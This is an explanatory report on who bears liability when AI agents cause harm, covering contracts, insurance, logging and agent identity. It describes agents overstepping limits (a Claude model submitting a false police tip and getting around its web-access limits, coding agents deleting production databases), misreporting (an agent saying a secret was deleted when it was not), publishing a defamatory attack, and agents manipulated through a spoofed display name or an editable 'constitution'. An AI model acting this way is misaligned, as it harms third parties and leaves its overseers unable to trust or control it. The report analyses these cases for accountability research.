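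Such incidents are also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. The fourth dated from January 2026, but the company discovered it only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

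### The false tip in Philadelphia

Less serious incidents can be harder to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

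The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Like the buyer's approval limit in the solvent case, these rules did not cover the relevant danger. Someone who runs an agent on random websites should expect it to encounter forms that real people read. A rule against submitting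 any form without permission would have prevented the false tip, but it would also have made some of the example tasks impossible.

Most of the legal remedies discussed so far would do little here. The tip injured nobody, damaged no property and apparently used no police resources before the police learned of it. The crime of giving false information to the police generally requires a person who knew that it was false. But whether Anthropic was careless doesn't depend on the spam filter. With a less effective one, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or suspected an innocent man.

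The police could still reasonably expect an explanation and better safeguards, and they objected most to the delay. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, on September 28, and another nine to tell them, on October 7. The department put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable".

The nine days are fairly easy to defend, since the company had to work out what had happened and whom to tell, but the 72 days are harder to judge. By July 30 Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had entered real systems during tests, so it had good reason to look for other unintended contact with outsiders. But a search for break-ins would not necessarily reveal an ordinary web form among millions of transcripts. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which addresses the danger more directly than a faster search would.

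Hugging Face could at least detect intruders on its own servers, whereas the Philadelphia police learned that an AI had written the tip only because Anthropic found it and told them.

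## Contracts and insurance between the firms

OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it had no vendor or customer to share the cost with. Firms in an agent chain usually have vendors or customers, and they settle much of who pays before anything goes wrong. The solvent fire did 200,000 euros of damage to the buyer's plant, and how much the buyer recovers depends largely on a contract it accepted when it bought the software.

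### What the standard terms provide

A warranty is a promise about the product, and a disclaimer withdraws promises that the law would otherwise imply. A cap limits what one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to pay if an outsider sues the other party. Acceptable-use terms list what the customer may not do.

Model suppliers promise little about how their models will perform. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, provide its models "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate or fit for any purpose. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement goes slightly further and warrants that the service will broadly match its documentation. But a model that skips checks would still meet that warranty if the documentation warned that it sometimes does so. Companies that make agents promise no more. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover the coding agent Cursor,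 also disclaim all warranties.

| Provider | Most it will pay the customer | Losses it excludes | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees for the previous 12 months | Indirect losses, including lost profits, production and data | Those related to the customer's inputs or to prohibited use |
| OpenAI | Payments in the previous 12 months, with no cap for gross negligence | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions | Those related to the customer's applications, content or breach of the agreement |
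| Anysphere | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Those related to misuse, breach of the terms or infringing inputs |

AI vendors usually cap their own liability, although large customers can often negotiate better terms. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, reported in March 2025 that 88 percent of AI vendors had such a cap.

Both labs also promise to defend customers against claims that the labs' services infringe someone's intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise about injuries. Under OpenAI's agreement, the vendor may even have to indemnify the lab for an injury, because the purchasing agent would be a "customer application". If the driver sued the lab and won, the vendor would have to reimburse the lab for the damages and its legal costs. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so a small vendor could owe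 far more than it paid for the model. Anthropic's version is narrower, though a lab using it might still seek indemnity by arguing that the outdated catalogue entry was an input from the vendor.

Breaking an acceptable-use term can also be expensive. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from using its services in ways that break the law or violate others' rights. If the purchasing agent used an old password to open the supplier's price list, the vendor might lose its protection against claims for indirect losses, even though nobody at the vendor knew about the password.

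The vendor could reply that the agent did this, not the vendor. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, address that argument for the company's own agent features by making users responsible for what those agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Contracts can thus settle attribution, which courts still find difficult, but only between the parties.

Firms also disclaim responsibility for whatever their products connect to. Anthropic does this for third-party features, and OpenAI's users connect outside apps at their own risk. Replit, which sells a coding agent, makes users responsible for tools they install themselves. Services that agents use have similar terms. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from the grocery service Instacart under which connecting an outside automated system is "at your own risk". Each clause is reasonable alone, because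 no firm can test every product that might connect to its own, but together they leave the deployer with most of the losses that arise from how products interact, such as the solvent fire.

### How the buyer comes to keep 170,000 euros

Suppose the buyer paid the vendor 30,000 euros in the year before the fire, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. Even if the buyer proves that the vendor broke the contract, it recovers 30,000 euros and bears the other 170,000 euros of the loss. It probably gets nothing for the weeks the plant stood idle, because such contracts usually exclude lost production.

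The cap also protects firms further up the chain. The vendor could try to recover what it paid from the catalogue firm under their contract. But it paid only 30,000 euros, so it can recover no more than that, even if the outdated entry was the main cause of the fire.

The buyer has some ways around the cap. English law lets a business limit its liability for negligent damage to property only if the limit is reasonable, and California does not let a contract limit damages for wilful injury. If the vendor's contract, like OpenAI's, excluded gross negligence from the cap, the buyer could argue that hiding the failed tests was grossly negligent.

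It could also sue the lab or the catalogue firm, but it has no contract with either, so it would have to prove carelessness under tort law.

None of these contracts binds the injured driver, because a contract can limit the rights only of people who agreed to it. Otherwise the buyer and the vendor could remove the claims of anyone who visits the plant. In England, a business could not exclude liability for negligently injuring him even if he had signed a contract that said so.

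The contracts can still affect who ends up paying his 60,000 euros. Suppose the buyer pays him in full and asks a solvent vendor for its 30 percent share, 18,000 euros. If the cap covers every claim connected with the contract, as Anthropic's does, and the vendor has already paid 30,000 euros for the plant, it may owe nothing more.

Disputes about these clauses seldom produce public rulings. Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration, and Anthropic's European customers must bring their claims before a single arbitrator in Dublin. A vendor can therefore learn little from how earlier disputes ended.

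### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. It deleted his live production database although he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent then told him the data was gone for good. Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin ignored this, tried Replit's rollback function and got everything back.

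Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", as NDTV reported, and to separate test databases from live ones. The refund seems to have been a goodwill gesture. According to a copy of the commercial agreement Replit adopted in February 2026, after the incident, the company caps its liability at twelve months' payments and excludes business interruption. The agreement also requires customers to defend Replit if their use of the platform "harms a third party".

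Replit supplied both the agent and the database service, so Lemkin knew whom to complain to. The second case involved more firms. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent found a powerful access token and sent one command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

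PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Cursor's agent and Railway's interface in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes final. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that Cursor's maker and Anthropic had announced nothing comparable. There is no public sign that any of the three companies paid PocketOS compensation.

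Their published terms suggest that none of them had to. Under Anysphere's current terms, a customer who lets Cursor run code without review accepts "all risks", including data loss. Even if that clause didn't apply, a customer paying $20 a month could recover no more than $120. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, dated January 2026, makes customers responsible for their own backups and excludes liability for data loss and recovery, except in cases such as gross negligence. PocketOS may have had different terms with either company. If it reached Claude only through Cursor, it had no contract with Anthropic.

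Railway probably restored the data because it was the only firm that could, and perhaps because Crane's complaint had attracted attention. A customer without an audience might have waited longer for a reply. The rental companies had even less protection than PocketOS. They lost bookings and working time, which are purely financial losses that negligence law often does not cover. Their only contract was with PocketOS, a small business that had just suffered the same outage.

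### What insurers have done

A fire policy would probably pay for the damage to the buyer's plant, because such policies usually cover fire whether a clerk or an AI agent ordered the liquid. The insurer would then take over the buyer's claim against the vendor, still subject to the cap, so it could recover 30,000 euros and would bear the other 170,000 itself.

Liability insurance, which pays when a firm owes someone compensation, is becoming less certain to cover AI. Older policies rarely mentioned AI, so they often covered it by default. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes injuries and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

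These clauses are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them. But the purchasing agent runs on a generative model, and an insurer could argue under a broad clause that the driver's burns arose from the model. He would still have a claim against the vendor, but if the vendor were insolvent, there might be no insurer to pay it.

Other insurers sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard.

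Armilla's policy was designed to pay out when a model performs much worse than it did at the start, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. An agent that has skipped one data sheet in 10,000 since its first day has not got worse, so a policy limited to deterioration would not cover the solvent fire.

There is little public evidence on what AI insurance costs or how many firms buy it. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries in 2025. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Respondents may not follow through, however, and the insurance industry has an obvious reason to publicize their interest.

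Insurers' caution is understandable. The earlier estimate was that one in 10,000 orders for a substitute chemical leads to a fire costing 260,000 euros. A buyer that places 100 such orders a year therefore has an expected loss of 2,600 euros, which is roughly what cover should cost before the insurer's expenses. But if the insurer knows only that the chance of a fire is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 per order, the right figure could be anywhere from 260 to 26,000 euros.

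Insurance is harder to provide when many firms depend on the same model. If 10,000 insured firms each have a separate 1 percent chance of a claim in a year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will usually receive between 80 and 120. If they all depend on one model with a 1 percent chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average is the same, but all 10,000 firms claim in the year it fails. Few insurers could survive that without a limit on their total exposure.

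### Whether the losses end up in the right place

Contracts and insurance close one kind of gap: it is seldom unclear which firm bears a loss, because the terms and liability caps usually leave most of it with the deployer. Some would call this efficient, because the buyer knew the temperature of its bath and could insure its own plant, while a lab that earns a few cents from an order cannot reasonably cover damage to a factory. If vendors had to accept unlimited liability, they would charge every customer for it, including those that only make low-risk purchases such as paper clips.

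The objection is that caps also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Counting only the damage to the plant, each unchecked order carries an expected loss of 20 euros (200,000 ÷ 10,000), of which the vendor bears 3 euros under the cap. The vendor would still gain by running a data-sheet check that cost 1 euro, but not one that cost 5 euros, even though the 5-euro check would also be well worth its cost.

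The buyer could in principle pay for the check, but it would first have to know the risk, and in the solvent case the vendor had the test results. An insurer could help by asking for those results before setting a price, or by refusing cover when the check is turned off. Contracts therefore work fairly well between large firms that can negotiate and investigate each other. They are a much less convincing solution for a small business that clicked "I agree" and would learn of the failed tests only after a fire.

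American rail law, by contrast, lets the owner of goods moved by several carriers claim for loss or damage from the carrier that issued the receipt or the one that delivered the goods, without finding out where the damage occurred. Under the statute, published on govinfo, that carrier can then recover what it paid from the carrier on whose line the damage happened. The statute also restricts how far carriers can limit their liability. A similar rule for agent chains would make the vendor pay for the catalogue firm's mistake first and reclaim the money afterwards. This would give the vendor good reason to ask how old the catalogue's entries were before connecting its agent to them.

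## Tracing an act to its operator, and agents without one

The rule for rail freight works because the owner of the goods holds a receipt with a carrier's name on it. A person harmed by an AI agent may have no such document. The driver in the solvent case knows whose plant he was visiting, but he can learn about the vendor, the catalogue firm and the lab only from records that other people keep. Without those records, he may have a valid legal claim but no way to prove it, or nobody to bring it against.

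### What an investigator would need

An investigator first has to establish whose agent sent each message, what that agent was authorized to do, and who authorized it. The investigator then has to be able to match the firms' logs with each other, and some rule has to require the firms to keep those logs and hand them over. In the solvent case, one missing record could defeat one claim without affecting the others.

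| Missing record | What nobody could then show | Claim it would damage most |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who ran the sales agent | That the supplier itself confirmed the liquid was suitable | The buyer's contract claim against the supplier |
| The manager's instruction and the agent's settings | That the buyer allowed substitutes and left the check off | The driver's negligence claim against the buyer |
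| The catalogue's reply on that Monday | That the listed flash point was 46 °C, if the firm has since corrected it | Any claim against the catalogue firm |
| The list of files the purchasing agent received and opened | That the agent had the correct data sheet and did not use it | The driver's claims against the vendor |
| The version of the model that ran | Whether the same model would skip the sheet again | Any claim against the lab |

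Even the damaged claims might partly survive, because witnesses could still describe how the buyer's staff put an unfamiliar liquid into a warm bath, whatever happened to the agent's settings.

Two complete logs can be useless for establishing the order of events if their clocks disagree. Suppose the supplier's log shows that it sent the data sheet at 9:58, and the vendor's log shows that the purchasing agent placed the order at 10:01. The agent apparently had the sheet for three minutes and ignored it. But if the vendor's clock was five minutes fast, the agent actually ordered at 9:56, before the supplier sent the sheet. Firms can avoid this problem by including in each message a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents of the message it answers. An order containing the data sheet's fingerprint would prove that the sheet had already arrived, whatever the clocks showed.

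The logs also have to be kept long enough to support a claim. An injured person in England generally has three years to sue, so a log that the vendor deletes after 30 days will rarely help. EU product liability law counts a missing log against the vendor only if the log was legally required. Hu and colleagues chose their foreseeability test partly so that a firm can't benefit from poor documentation. The test works against a vendor that avoids learning how its agent behaves, but it can't replace a lost record of what the catalogue returned that morning.

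Some victims have their own records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July break-in, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026). The agents had acted on Hugging Face's own servers, whereas no part of the solvent order passed through a computer the driver controlled.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found responsibility hard to assign even though they knew everyone involved in their experiment and had the full chat logs. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, a memory and messaging services. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands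 on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks to find their weaknesses.

In one case, a researcher named Natalie gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When Natalie kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option, and did so after she confirmed. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it had wiped only its local setup, which its owner had to reinstall. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

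Agents also gave private information to people who had no right to it. Ash sent a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number but then passed on the full text of the email that contained it.

The most serious tracing failure came when a researcher changed a Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access. Natalie later used the same trick to make Ash email its contacts an invented accusation against a named man. In a log that recorded only display names, all of these orders would have appeared to come from the owner.

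The agents resisted other attacks, including commands hidden in images and a request to forge an email's sender. The experiment shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't document every failed attempt.

Shapira and colleagues name five candidates for responsibility in the email case: Natalie, Ash, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of OpenClaw, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose among the five, and add that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach the choice differently. Assigning responsibility seems easier than they suggest. Natalie knew that the account belonged to someone else and confirmed the reset, so she would clearly be culpable outside an agreed experiment. The owner and OpenClaw's developers would have to explain why the agent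 had such broad access. The case is closer to Kiener's abundance of responsible people than to a responsibility gap. But this is easy to see only because the conversation survives. In ordinary use, the owner might have found a broken email account and no trace of Natalie.

A different case supports their worry better. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash sent the link to another agent unprompted. If the second agent had then harmed someone, an investigator would have needed both agents' logs and the document's editing history to find out who wrote the instruction.

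### Identifiers, signatures and the Agent Name Service

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can't reliably authenticate the person giving it orders. Ordinary software outside the model can check identities much better, and most designs rely on such software to do it.

The simplest design is an identifier that works like a car's number plate. It accompanies everything the agent sends, and a registrar knows who operates the agent. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, Alan Chan and others propose adding shared channels for reporting incidents and reversing harmful actions.

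An identifier shows whose agent placed an order but not what the agent was allowed to buy. Signed delegation adds a record of that permission. The buyer would use a secret digital key to sign a statement that this agent may buy degreasing solvents for up to 5,000 euros per order until the end of the year. The agent would attach the statement to its order, and the supplier's software would check the signature with a matching public key. If anyone had altered the limit, the check would fail. An agent that passed part of the job to a second agent would sign a narrower permission for it, so an investigator could follow the signatures back to the buyer.

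This would largely settle the dispute over the supplier's 3,800 euros, and it might have prevented the fire. If the signed permission had required a flash point of at least 45 °C, the supplier's system could have rejected the order. But someone at the buyer would have had to think of that condition. A signature proves what a firm permitted, but the firm may still have been careless in permitting it.

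Hu and colleagues want a more ambitious measure, a continuous provenance record that links each component to the firm that built, deployed or maintained it and shows what each firm could have known at the time. They also want someone to be able to use the record to stop an agent before it does irreversible harm. The agent should not keep this record, given that Ash reported a deletion that had not happened. DeBardeleben offers a good general rule that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

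The Agent Name Service (ANS), a Linux Foundation project since November 10, 2026, is an attempt to standardize agent identity. It builds on the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of website names, and on the certificates that websites use to prove that a connection is genuine. An agent's name contains a version number and its operator's domain, as in "ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com". Another agent can check that the registration is current and that the agent it is talking to holds the right key. A public log is meant to expose unauthorized changes to the registration.

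According to CIO Dive, the plan in June was for Agent Name Service (ANS) to let others verify whom an agent represents, what it may do, and whether its code and history are unchanged. The seven documents announced in November cover naming, registration, monitoring and authentication, but permissions are not on that list. ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts. ANS could have assured the purchasing agent that it was dealing with the supplier's own domain. ANS would be less useful with a stranger, because control of a domain doesn't reveal who registered it, and people can register one under a false name.

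All these designs reduce privacy. If a person's shopping assistant carries a permanent identifier, every shop can recognize it and link her purchases. Logs can also expose business secrets. The supplier's log, for example, may reveal the lowest price it would have accepted. A registrar could make purchases harder to link by issuing changeable identifiers and disclosing the owner only under a court order. To protect its secrets, each firm could publish only a daily fingerprint of its log. Outsiders couldn't read the log from the fingerprint, but the firm could no longer alter the log unnoticed.

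Adoption may be harder. Eleven organizations support ANS, compared with more than 150 for the A2A protocol, and an identifier is of little use until most firms check for one. Hu and colleagues point out that when a firm tests how components behave together, everyone benefits but only that firm pays, so without regulation each firm does best by not testing. Firms have even less incentive to keep logs, because their logs may be used as evidence against them.

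### The attack by MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

In the series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how he tried to find out who was responsible for a written attack on him, which was about 1,100 words long and, in his view, defamatory. Its author called itself MJ Rathbun and was apparently an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh collected the account's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it can't show whether a person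 had told the software to attack him.

Shambaugh compares the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which published an article about the affair containing invented quotations from him that one of its reporters had produced with AI. The site admitted this, the reporter apologized, and readers knew whom to criticize. Both cases involved a misuse of AI that harmed Shambaugh, but no named person was behind the agent's publication.

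The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the agent a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes in his next post, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment from someone, they usually gave answers like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Once the criticism began, they told the agent only to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

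The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

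The answer matters a good deal for blame, because an operator who ordered the attack intended the harm, while one who didn't was careless. He thinks it matters less than people suppose, since easy harassment on demand and software that attacks critics by itself are both alarming. But even on the most charitable account, this person told an agent to stand its ground, answer critics without asking and publish without review. An unfair attack on somebody was a foreseeable result, so losing control of the agent doesn't excuse the operator.

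Shambaugh had nobody to name in a claim. The operator could post on the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled the account but not who they were. They had used models from several providers, so no one company saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh found some clues to their identity but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. In the United States, he could probably have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub and the model providers to disclose account records. That takes money, and courts usually want evidence that a claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

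Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which may have destroyed some of the evidence. Shambaugh had reasonably asked for the agent to be shut down, but he had also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. A better rule would require an operator to stop the agent and keep a copy of its files.

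### When there is no operator to sue

In the documented case of the agent MJ Rathbun, the victim could not name the operator, but somebody was still running the agent and reading its messages. An operator may also be insolvent, as any defendant may be, though no victim in the AI incidents described so far is known to have gone unpaid for that reason.

An agent with no owner is still hypothetical. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes one that would earn enough to pay for its own server and keep running for years after its owner died. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes another that would move money into a wallet only it controlled and copy itself to a rented computer. Lopez, who runs an organization that works on AI rights, writes that nobody has documented such a system but that current technology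 would allow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so they are not an example.

When an agent's owner dies, the agent would usually still have an owner in law, because property passes to heirs or, if there are none, generally to the state. The practical danger is that the heirs don't know the agent exists.

### Registration, bonds and legal personhood

Leibo and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, suggest requiring agents to be registered before they can trade. A registrar would verify the operator's identity, record a fingerprint of the agent's code and perhaps take a deposit. Companies that supply models could refuse to serve an unregistered agent, and a court could punish a harmful agent by cancelling its registration. In another version, the registrar would accept an agent only if someone agreed to supervise it, and the supervisor would share any sanction.

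Registration would probably work well for businesses like the buyer, which want suppliers to trust their agents. It would do less to identify operators who want to stay hidden. Shambaugh points out that people can run open models on their own computers, where no company can check a registration. A banned agent could also copy itself and apply under a new name, though requiring a deposit for each name makes this more expensive.

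Deposits and insurance also deal with operators who can't pay, but a deposit large enough to cover a loss is expensive. On the earlier estimate, a buyer's expected fire losses are 2,600 euros a year. To guarantee payment for one fire with its own money, the buyer would have to set aside 260,000 euros, which at 5 percent interest costs 13,000 euros a year. Insurance should be much cheaper because the insurer spreads the risk over many customers. But while insurers are excluding AI from their policies, a legislature can't usefully make insurance compulsory unless it also makes sure that somebody sells it.

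The most controversial proposal is to make some agents legal persons, as companies are. Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it if a distant owner fails to appear. An agent with legal personality could hold money, and a court could similarly take that money or shut the agent down without first finding its owner. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that such agents are conscious, and they would not give them every right a human has.

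The usual objection is that firms would use such persons to shed liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous robots, and Diamantis, Joanna Bryson and Thomas Grant warned that year that such a status could become a liability shield. Leibo and colleagues' own Roman precedent shows this danger, because a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business and be liable only up to the fund's value. If the purchasing agent had a fund of 20,000 euros and the buyer's liability stopped there, the driver would lose 40,000 of his 60,000 euros unless he could recover it from another firm.

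Leibo and colleagues could reply that personhood is most useful when nobody can identify the owner, so there is no firm to protect. But if an agent without a known owner pays only from its own fund, an operator who hides will pay less than one who registers. Legislators could avoid this by keeping operators fully liable if they are found. The agent's fund would then be an extra source of payment, which a compulsory deposit could also provide without making the agent a person.

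Some scholars whom Leibo and colleagues cite argue that agents that own property would have something to lose, and so a reason to behave. DeBardeleben is sceptical, because most current systems have no lasting interest in their own future. He adds that if developers gave systems such an interest, the systems might resist shutdown or hide their defects. He prefers to keep responsibility with the organizations that deploy them.

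The ship comparison supports lawsuits against assets better than it supports personhood. American courts already hear forfeiture cases against cash and cars without treating them as people. Even an ownerless agent would need somebody's computer to run on, and probably an exchange to turn its cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A court could order the hosting company to preserve the agent's files and stop running it, and order the exchange to freeze its funds.
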